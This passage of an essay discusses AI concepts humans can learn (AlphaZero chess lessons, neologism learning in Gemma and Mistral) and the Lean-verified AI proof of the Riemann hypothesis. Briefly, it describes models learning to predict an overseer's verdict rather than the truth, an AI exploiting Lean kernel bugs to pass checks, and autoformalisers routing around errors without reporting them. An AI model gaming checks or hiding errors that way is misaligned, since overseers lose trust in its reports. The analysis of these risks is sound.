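*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about training by feedback. In one example, a model learns to predict whether computer programs are correct from an engineer's labels. If the engineer's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, any model that performs optimally under all conditions will predict the engineer's verdicts rather than the truth. Training may still produce a model that predicts the engineer's verdicts if the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on trickier programs.

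This second theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It also assumes a training method that doesn't favour any one of several equally capable models, so it doesn't rule out methods that favour honest ones, perhaps by examining the models' internal activity.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an attempt to influence how a model generalises. During training, the model gives answers for overseers of varying quality, and once deployed, it is supposed to answer as if for an ideal overseer. This is meant to make it draw on knowledge that no actual overseer could check. But it might instead imitate an extremely capable person who still lacks some of the model's concepts.

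Friedl and colleagues assume the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the system's model. A modern physicist would face the same difficulty if a Florentine experimenter asked whether a red-hot needle or a warm bath has the greater degree of heat. Either answer would mislead the Florentine, so the physicist would first have to teach the difference between heat and temperature.

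## Teaching people concepts found inside machines

Unlike the Florentine who learns about heat and temperature from a physicist, people who want to learn a machine concept usually have no teacher who already understands it. They first have to find the concept in the network, then learn it without a word or definition for it. The best evidence that this can work comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) took concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title.

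### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and a search program. The network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search program explores these moves several moves ahead and selects the line of play that leads to the best position. It also records the worse lines it explored. Schut and colleagues compared the good lines with the worse ones to look for concepts.

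A *concept vector* is a direction in a network's internal activity that stands for a concept. In practice it is a list of numbers, *v*, as long as the list that makes up the activity of one layer of the network. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. The method looks for a *v* that scores higher at each move of the good line than at the same move of a worse one:

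*v · activity on the good line > v · activity on the worse line*

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (5, 2, 7) on the good line and (1, 2, 8) on the worse line. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 5 and 1, so it meets the condition. Many other vectors would too, so the method picks the one whose numbers have the smallest total, ignoring minus signs, so most of them are zero. One of the real layers has 16,384 numbers, and the same vector has to meet the condition at every move and against several worse lines that branch off at different points. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the condition is reversed.

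To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions in which the final AlphaZero and an earlier version preferred different moves. The final version was 75 points higher on chess's Elo rating scale, so it would score about 61 per cent against the earlier one. According to Kim, both already played better than any human.

### Teachable and new

Many of the vectors that meet these conditions are of little use, because they represent ideas that every player knows or fit only a single position. The first filter keeps a vector only if another network can learn from it. For each vector, the researchers collected example positions in which it separated the good line from a worse one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of these positions, trained it on the final version's choices in some of them, and tested it on the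 rest. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

Students trained on examples of one concept improved much faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. They also did better on random positions, so the examples must have taught them something broader than the one concept.

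The second filter removes concepts that human games already contain. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted the main patterns of activity from each collection. They then tried to rebuild every concept vector by combining patterns from one collection or the other:

*novelty = error using patterns from human games − error using patterns from AlphaZero's games*

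A vector passed the second filter if its novelty was above zero for every number of patterns the researchers used. About 27 per cent of the remaining vectors failed. Of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

Some humans may already know a concept that passes the second filter, since players may know ideas that rarely come up in their games. But AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity in the network than human games did, although the positions themselves were no more varied. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games gave 8,269 independent patterns, compared with 7,857 for human games.

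### Four grandmasters

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. The player first chose moves in four positions per concept, then saw the same positions with the lines AlphaZero would have played. Finally, the player chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. The researchers divided the positions between the first and last stages at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

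| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published table gives the last change as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.) Overall, the players found AlphaZero's move in 25 per cent of the positions before studying and 47 per cent afterwards. Kim says that coaches can spend weeks, months or sometimes years teaching players of this strength one new thing, which makes this much improvement from a few examples remarkable.

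Four players and 103 answers are still very few. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about 7 standard errors above zero. But that standard error looks too small. With that split between concepts and a total gain of 11 positions, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3, which puts the gain less than 3 standard errors above zero. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the gain, but the evidence is weaker than reported. Because only one player studied each concept, we can't tell whether a failure was due to the concept or to the player.

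The lack of a control group is a bigger weakness. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions might do better simply by looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and answer that top players look for such moves anyway. That is reasonable, but the researchers compared the student networks with others trained on random positions, and the players had no similar comparison. The researchers could have added one without recruiting more players, by also testing each player on concepts whose examples that player had not seen. Equal improvement on those would mean that the player had learned AlphaZero's general style and not the particular concepts. Since the networks trained on random positions also improved, this may well have happened to some extent. Even so, the players would have learned something from a machine that they had not learned from people.

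### Learning a concept that nobody can define

In one of the positions, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This took two moves instead of one, but the pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Players usually value a queen at 9 points and those two pieces at 6 together, and rarely give up a queen except for an immediate gain such as checkmate. AlphaZero did it for a lasting advantage, and the sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had stayed where it was.

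In another position for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. The player who studied this concept found AlphaZero's move in none of four positions before studying it and in two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what the two examples have in common. They suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats for long-term goals, often by improving where the pieces stand, but warn that this description may not capture it fully.

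The grandmasters never saw a definition, or even a label showing which positions belonged together. The researchers gave them only AlphaZero's moves, Kim says, because methods for generating explanations can go wrong. So the players learned from examples, much as Kuhn's physics students learn "force", except that the players' teachers could not define the concept either. But the test can't show exactly which concept a player learned, because a player might have formed a slightly different one that led to the same moves in the test positions.

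Expertise probably mattered a great deal. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for new words, borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can learn with help what is just beyond their ability alone. Grandmasters' understanding of chess is closer than anyone else's to what AlphaZero has learned. Kim, who is not a strong player, spent hours if not days trying to understand just one of these concepts.

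### A teacher with no human past

AlphaZero never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in its network. People and the program had apparently developed some of the same concepts by playing the same game. The grandmasters' results suggest that people can also learn some of the program's other concepts. A machine therefore doesn't have to start with human concepts for people to learn from it.

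This is encouraging for language models, which have the added advantage of sharing a vocabulary with people. But chess is an unusually easy subject for this kind of teaching. The board shows players all the information the network receives, whereas a doctor cannot take in the 10,000 measurements a medical model might use. AlphaZero was also trained to win, which was the players' own goal, and a player could follow the moves and see why a plan worked.

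A network that starts with human concepts may still develop later ones that are hard to recognise. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts like control of the centre in a network that plays at grandmaster level. They identified these with up to 85 per cent accuracy from the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent from the deeper ones. The drop may be partly due to their method, since a network can store a concept in a form that a simple test misses. Still, the network seems to depart from human concepts while choosing a single move.

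### Asking a model what a word means

The concept behind the queen sacrifice still has no name. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should invent *neologisms*, or new words, for machine concepts. They accept that existing words may be able to describe such a concept at length, but a short word is easier to build on, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word also helps researchers avoid assuming that a machine's concept matches their own, as they tend to do when they call a pattern in a network "sentiment".

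A new word is useful to people only if they can find out what it means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether a language model could explain a new word's meaning. They added a new token to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and gave it the numbers that represent an unrelated word, such as "accurate", as a starting point. Each training example paired a question ending in "Give me a ~concept answer", where "~concept" is the new token, with a suitable response, such as one that was only a sentence long. Training changed only the new token's numbers, so the model had to interpret the new word using what it had already learned.

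They did this for seven concepts, with 2,100 training examples for each, and tried every new word on 100 further questions. The score is the share of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples that the word closes:

*share of gap closed = (result with the word − usual result) ÷ (result in the training examples − usual result)*

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 per cent of this gap, which corresponds to answers of about two sentences.

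They then asked the model what each word meant, although its training had included no descriptions of the words. For a word that stood for wrong answers, the model wrote that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The researchers asked the model twelve such questions and had Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, condense the replies into a single instruction. They then used the instruction in place of the new word to see whether it had the same effect, a test they call *plug-in evaluation*. They also tested single words the model gave as synonyms.

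| Concept in the training examples | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions work well on average, but a high score doesn't make a description accurate. The one for wrong answers scored 127 per cent, meaning it produced answers even more wrong than the training examples. It was an instruction to reply with random words, strings of characters and misspellings. A fluent answer that names the wrong capital of France is also wrong, but it doesn't fit this description. For "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected how often the model used the word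 in its replies, in which case even the 32 per cent score may not come from the model's explanation.

People already have all seven concepts. That is sensible for a first test, because the researchers need to know the right answer to judge the model's description. In a further experiment, they trained a new word for answers to which Gemini gives a higher probability than to its standard answer, a concept for which English has no everyday word. The new word produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the model saw five examples instead. This experiment tested whether the word could control the model, but not whether the model could explain the word to people.

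### The word "lack"

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes an early trial in which researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word that stood for one-sentence answers. One was "lack", which they first took for a mistake. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to the length of the training examples. Asked for a lack answer about how to make tiramisu, it wrote: "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

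Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they look odd to people but affect models in much the same way as the new word. Another is "unrivaled", which made answers more flattering. "Lack" works on two models, which is less surprising because Google made both.

A machine-only synonym can express a concept people already have, such as brevity. Anyone can understand the sentence "When you say 'lack' to Gemma, it gives short answers." People just didn't know that the word was linked to the concept. The researchers did learn from the example that "lack" had picked up a feature of the training examples that their own label left out, because asking for a single sentence doesn't produce the same clipped tone.

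It also shows a limit of plug-in evaluation, which tests a description on a model. "Lack" does fairly well in that test, but a person asked to write a "lack" answer would have little idea what to do. To find out whether a description can teach people, researchers would have to give it to people and see whether they can sort new examples correctly, as Schut and colleagues did with chess moves.

### Later tests of the method

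Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two new words on another company's model, Mistral 7B. One word stood for answers of under 50 words and closed 95.5 per cent of the gap, compared with 94.8 per cent when the model was given the instruction that had produced the training examples. The other stood for answers suited to schoolchildren and closed 69.2 per cent, compared with 85.7 per cent for the instruction. A new word therefore seems to add little when ordinary English already expresses the concept.

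The two words also combined badly. When the researchers used both, the answers closed only 23.4 per cent of the gap for child-friendliness. This is some evidence against the idea that new words will combine as "house" does, although Hewitt and colleagues had more success when they trained several words together. Mistral gave sensible synonyms, such as "brief" and "succinct" for the first word, but it also described child-friendly answers with invented words like "poornessily". Park and colleagues think these may have been failed attempts to write the new token, so an unfamiliar word from a model may not name an unfamiliar concept.

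Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, set a stricter test for whether a model had learned a new word. The model had to recognise which answers the word applied to, and choose consistently which of two answers had more of the quality, whichever came first. In trials with two small models and three concepts, words learned only through requests like "Give me a ~concept answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases. When training used questions, such as asking the model to name the quality in an answer or pick the change that would remove it, 17 of 18 runs passed, and the other narrowly failed.

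So a model can learn to act on a word without learning to recognise what it stands for. The same could be true of the grandmasters, whose test only required them to choose moves. A player who fully grasps a concept should also be able to recognise further cases of it and draw inferences from it. Researchers could test for this by mixing positions from several concepts and asking the players which belong together.

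*Skill Neologisms* extends the method from styles of answer to skills, again without changing the model's weights. For Mistral, a new word is a list of 4,096 numbers, which the model can use as soon as it has them. A person would learn nothing from reading the list and would still need a description or examples.

### The double pendulum

In an earlier study at Columbia University, by contrast, the machine's concepts worked but the researchers could not understand all of them. In 2022 Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues published a program that analyzes videos of moving objects to find the smallest set of numbers it needs to predict what happens next. One video showed a double pendulum, a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end. Physicists describe its state with four variables: the angles of the two arms and how fast each angle is changing.

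The program estimated that it needed 4.7 variables, which the researchers considered close enough to four. Using four variables, it predicted the motion well. Two of them seemed to correspond roughly to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with speeds, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match.

A little algebra explains how this can happen. Suppose *a* is the angle of the first arm and *s* is the speed of the second, in suitable units. A program could use these two variables instead:

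*p = a + s*

*q = a − s*

Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can recover the originals, since *a* = (*p* + *q*) ÷ 2 and *s* = (*p* − *q*) ÷ 2. The new pair predicts the motion equally well, although people wouldn't think to measure either variable. There are infinitely many such pairs, most of them much more complicated. Each time the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones, since nothing in the program favored variables that people would find natural.

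The researchers failed to match the variables to quantities they already knew, but people might still be able to learn them. The researchers might have got further by showing people the video with the value of one mystery variable beside it, letting them guess the value in new scenes, and correcting their guesses. This would probably work for a simple mixture like *p*. For a complicated one, people might learn to guess the value without understanding pendulums any better, and they would have to start again with every new run of the program.

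### What made the chess lessons work

Schut and colleagues chose examples that shared a concept, each showing a good plan where a worse one was available. The players practised by choosing a move before they saw AlphaZero's, which gave them feedback where their judgment differed. Because they had the same task as AlphaZero, they could work out for themselves why its move was better. After seeing one solution, a grandmaster explained that AlphaZero's quiet queen move stops an enemy knight, protects a pawn and prepares for a later sacrifice.

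The study didn't vary these conditions separately, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also gave the players only one round of feedback and limited time. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, so they can find out why a natural move fails. This would probably help most with the concepts the players didn't learn, since a single correct line may have several possible explanations.

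Doctors could learn what a hospital's neural network labels "high risk" in much the same way. They would judge a patient's record, see the network's label, and then change one detail at a time to find out when the label changes. They could create as many examples as they have time for, including borderline cases that are rare in ordinary records. A language model could help by suggesting which details to change and describing what the cases have in common. But since a model's description can be wrong even when it scores well, the doctors should check their understanding against the network's labels for new patients and against those patients' later outcomes.

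## Accepting a proof before anyone understands it

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, in 175,187 files. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared full confidence that it was correct. Mathematicians could rely on this discovery without having learned any ideas from it, whereas the grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's concepts to benefit from them.

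Bernhard Riemann put forward the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the sum

*ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …*

Mathematicians extend this function to every complex number except 1. It also equals a product with one factor for each prime, which is why its zeros (the points where it equals zero) reveal how the primes are spaced. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of ½, which puts them on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

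The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be. There are 78,498 primes below a million, while a standard estimate gives about 78,627, an error of 129. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes below *x* never grows much faster than √*x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is a million. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

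### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains statements and proofs written in a language similar to a programming language. A large, complicated part of Lean turns each proof into elementary steps. A much smaller part, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check requires no information about what a prime number is. Proofs can use Mathlib, a library of mathematics that human experts have checked, and three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof pick a member from any nonempty collection.

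Someone writing a proof in Lean can put the word "sorry" where a piece is missing and carry on. The gap then appears as an extra axiom when anyone lists the axioms the theorem depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran this check and found only the three standard axioms.

The proof also introduces many definitions, and some of them may be machine concepts that nobody has learned. This doesn't weaken the result, because Lean allows only definitions that add no new conclusions about what could already be stated without them. A strange definition can make the argument hard to follow, but it can't make the kernel accept a false conclusion. The only definitions that affect what the theorem claims are those its statement depends on.

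### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained four questions people should ask before they believe that an AI-written Lean proof establishes a theorem, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog. The Lean and Mathlib communities went through the same questions.

| Question | What could go wrong | Answer for the Riemann proof |
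|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | The code states a different claim | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it |
| Does the code compile? | Files are missing or contain errors | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | The code gives a familiar name an easier meaning | Two independent programs matched the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
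| Is the proof valid? | A false step exploits a bug in the kernel | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

Even a short statement can be formalized incorrectly. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a^n* + *b^n* = *c^n* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. It still compiles, because Lean accepts a false statement as long as the file doesn't present it as proved.

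Code can also prove less than people assume. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who sees a paper with its Lean files could easily think they prove the main result, although OpenAI never said that they did.

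Long statements are harder to check. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the fact that the code proves the statement to be the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because a mistake in one of the definitions would probably have made the classification false. But it is much weaker evidence than having experts read the statement. If a machine proves a theorem about a concept that a machine invented, people will have to learn the concept to know what the theorem claims.

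Compiling a proof is simple in principle but can take a big computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the Riemann code took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine.

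The third question arises because an old word can be given a new meaning. If one of the 175,187 files had contained its own definition of the zeta function, the final theorem could have read exactly like the Riemann hypothesis while stating something trivial. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that states the theorem without proving it, using only definitions from Mathlib. The two comparison programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement.

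Buzzard's last question is serious because people had found a bug in Lean's kernel earlier in the year, and an AI system rewarded for passing the check might find another. The community therefore exported the proof as a plain data file, which can't run code, and gave it to checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

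On the first day, according to Sutherland's log, one checker took 28 minutes and con-leche took just over three. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron didn't process the file because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Another checker ran past its time limit on five files and accepted them when he raised the limit. None of the checkers found an error. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had found the proof, but the checkers are ordinary programs, he published his logs, and dozens of other people compiled the code themselves. The theorem could be false only if several separately written programs shared a mistake or many experts misread the statement.

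### The lines a person still has to read

According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, two of the files contain the whole claim, and the other 175,185 support it. The README of a later and shorter version, Luke Sernau's *grh-lean*, lists what anyone must read to trust the result: a file of statements, the five theorems in the main file, and the axioms, about twenty lines in all. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* quotes the README and removes each clause of these lines in turn to see what changes.

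In words, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is:

*if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½*

Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement is false, since ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 isn't ½. The clause about 1 is there for an odder reason. The zeta function has no value at 1, but in Lean every function has to have a value everywhere. The construction by Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, involves a division by zero at that point, which Lean treats as giving 0, and so ζ(1) comes out as

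*(γ − log 4π) ÷ 2 ≈ −0.977*

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. This number has no mathematical meaning. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis left out the clause about 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem. If the meaningless value had happened to be 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with primes. Since it isn't 0, Lean can prove that the statements with and without the clause are equivalent.

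Three more statements concern Dirichlet L-functions, and here even the difference between < and ≤ counts. One of these functions is

*L(s) = (1 − 2^(−s)) × ζ(s)*

The first factor is zero at *s* ≈ 9.06*i*, which has real part 0, and at infinitely many points directly above and below it. These are genuine zeros, and none of them is on the line at ½. The formal statement covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. If it had also covered real part 0, these zeros would have made it false, so nobody could have proved it.

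People have long used all the words in these lines. A mathematician who has never used Lean can learn to read them in an afternoon, without any concept that Claude may have formed while working on the proof. The case is so favourable because people understood the question in advance and a mechanical procedure could confirm the answer.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge had guided Claude through months of work, so he presumably knew the outline of the argument. Others had to reconstruct it from the code, and only one file contained any comments. The treemap's makers tried two automatic methods of identifying which area of mathematics each file belongs to, and the results matched only about half the time.

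The overall plan turned out to be fairly easy to describe. The illustrated guide *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* divides it into three steps.

1. Certain weighted sums over the primes stay below *x*^(½ + 9ε) for every *x* from *Y* to *Y*^1.5, where ε is as small as one likes and *Y* can be arbitrarily large.
2. A zero with a real part greater than ½ would make such sums too large, so there is no such zero.
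3. The other zeros come in pairs placed symmetrically about the line at ½. A zero to the left of it would have a partner to the right, so all of them lie on the line.

The second step works roughly because a zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the sums sometimes reach about *x*^0.6. When *x* is 10^100, that is 10^60, which is far above the limit of about 10^51 for ε = 0.001. This kind of reasoning is familiar to number theorists, and the guide reports that Lean can check the later steps separately, assuming the first. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses several advanced parts of modern number theory. The mathematician Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres quotes from *Quanta Magazine*, said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

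*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) comes closest to a full written account. Rubinstein posted 164 pages the day after the release and 265 pages the day after that, written with Claude and models from two other companies. The guide, which he calls a working draft, derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates that it proves and one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses stated in classical number theory, and proves none of them outright. Readers have to go back to the Lean code to find out why those hypotheses are true.

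Meanwhile, volunteers tried to shrink the code. According to Jay, they found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of it, while the rest builds the tools, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. But deleting everything the final theorems didn't use removed at most about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. An ordinary computer can build it in one or two hours. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in a little over five working weeks, compared with 24 years for the original. Rubinstein checked it by the next day, and six kernels accepted it. The two versions use different editions of Mathlib. Sutherland found the main definitions the same, but some of the definitions beneath them differ,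 and he had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

Sernau's group could safely work this fast because Lean checked the proof mechanically. They could replace nearly all of it and find out within hours whether they had broken it. With a written proof, an expert would have had to reread it after every change.

*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) argues that how easy a proof is to understand depends a great deal on its length, measured against a shared library of known concepts. A proof that repeats the same pattern a hundred times without naming it is longer and harder to follow than one that names the pattern once. If Letovsky is right, the definitions that replaced millions of lines would be a good place to look for new concepts, and nobody seems to have done this yet. But the shortest version isn't the most readable one. Sernau also released an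 edition for human readers, with explanations and a guide to its structure, that has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact edition.

On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, as Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. So within two weeks people had begun to explain it to each other. By 4 December, though, nobody seems to have published a complete proof that people could follow without the Lean code, or said they had read all of it. On the day of the release, Aaronson had predicted that extracting the ideas would take years.

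### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Rubinstein's guide raises the further problem that someone may understand a written account of a Lean proof without understanding the argument that Lean checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found a mismatch in the other direction, between a written proof and the Lean code translated from it.

A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose someone writes: "3 + 5 = 8, which is even, so the sum of any two odd numbers is even." The conclusion is true but the proof is worthless. Now an AI system has to turn it into Lean. It tries versions until one compiles, and ends up with

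*(2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2 × (a + b + 1)*

which does prove the theorem. Lean accepts it, and the author announces that a computer has checked the proof. In fact the computer has checked a different proof. As Bastounis and colleagues point out, success in this process depends only on whether the code proves the theorem. An AI system that meets an error in the text gets no reward for reporting it, and does better by finding a way round.

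Their main case is OpenAI's proof from September that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. It came as a long paper together with Lean code. One part shows that two solutions with the same starting point must be identical, and for this it needs an upper limit on a quantity involving pressure, within a region of size *R*. Let *B* measure how large the difference between the two flows is, let *A* measure how sharply this difference changes from place to place, and let *C* be a constant. The limits are

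*in the paper: (C ÷ R) × [(B + 1) × √B + R^(−3/4) × B^(3/4)]*

*in the Lean code: C × [(√B + 1) × (A ÷ R + 1 ÷ R²) + R^(−7/4) × B^(3/4)]*

The last terms are equal, but the first terms differ because only the Lean version involves *A*. The two proofs also reach their limits by different methods, and nobody can recover the paper's limit from the one in the code. Lean's check is therefore no evidence about this line of the paper, though the line may still be correct. The theorem holds either way, since Lean has checked a complete proof of it. But someone might take the limit from the paper, believing that a computer has verified it, and build new work on it.

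Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. The result concerns the worst cases for any mechanical translator, however good, and doesn't show how often translators fail on ordinary mathematics. Some mismatches are easy to find in practice. When the researchers asked OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra about this limit, it described the discrepancy in about three minutes.

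As Torres notes, the Riemann proof had no paper that the code could fail to match. But any explanation people now write is a translation from Lean into prose, and it could go wrong in the same ways. Bastounis and colleagues make this point about translating formal proofs back into prose in general. If an explanation is a valid but different proof, not much is lost, because people will understand why the theorem is true. A plausible explanation with a gap would be worse. Readers might overlook the gap because they already know that the theorem is true.

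### Whether an answer is enough

Responding to the Navier–Stokes result in *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that people have gained much less from such proofs than the headlines suggest.

1. Mathematicians want a proof to make it certain that a theorem is true, and also to let people grasp why, through ideas they can share and use again.
2. A formal proof that nobody understands provides only the certainty.
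3. A solution to a mathematical problem has to provide both.
4. So a formal proof that nobody understands is an answer, but not a solution.

Until recently, nobody had to distinguish having a valid proof from understanding it, because no mathematician could write an enormously complicated valid proof without grasping some of the ideas that made it work. AI systems have separated the two. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede extend the argument to Alpöge's result and add that people don't have to trust anyone when they accept a traditional proof, since in principle they can check it themselves.

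The third step is partly a choice about how to use the word "solution", which matters little. The point about trust is weaker than it looks, because anyone with about 50 gigabytes of computer memory can check the Riemann proof with con-leche in minutes, whereas very few people could check a long traditional proof in an unfamiliar field. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that running con-leche doesn't show people why the theorem is true.

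They also accept that the opposite failure, a proof written for people that leaves its readers unsure whether the theorem is true, is just as serious. An example came on the same day as Alpöge's announcement, when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A second expert had already spent months on it. Yet within hours, Torres reports, people who had gone through it with AI models were telling Vakil of problems in the argument.

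The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, puts more weight on usefulness. He argues that understanding can't be separated from use, because people who don't understand a subject don't know which questions to ask. He says current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, and often produce "math slop", meaning arguments that may be correct and even contain important new ideas, but are cryptic, badly motivated and miserable to read. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the work that a quick fix leaves for later. In mathematics, the people who do that work get less credit than whoever solved the problem.

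Cohn wrote this two months before the Riemann proof, whose 17 million lines of code, with hardly a comment, fit his description very well. But within five days of the release, the same company had used the same family of models to replace the code with a version over 200 times shorter. Models can evidently do some of the cleaning up, and the gap between solving and explaining may not be permanent.

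Certainty alone also has more uses than Cohn allows. Mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and on 20 November the "if" disappeared from those that need only the version for Dirichlet L-functions. One of them concerns a test that Gary Miller published in 1976 for whether a number *n* is prime. It tries out a series of smaller numbers, and under the hypothesis it is enough to try those up to

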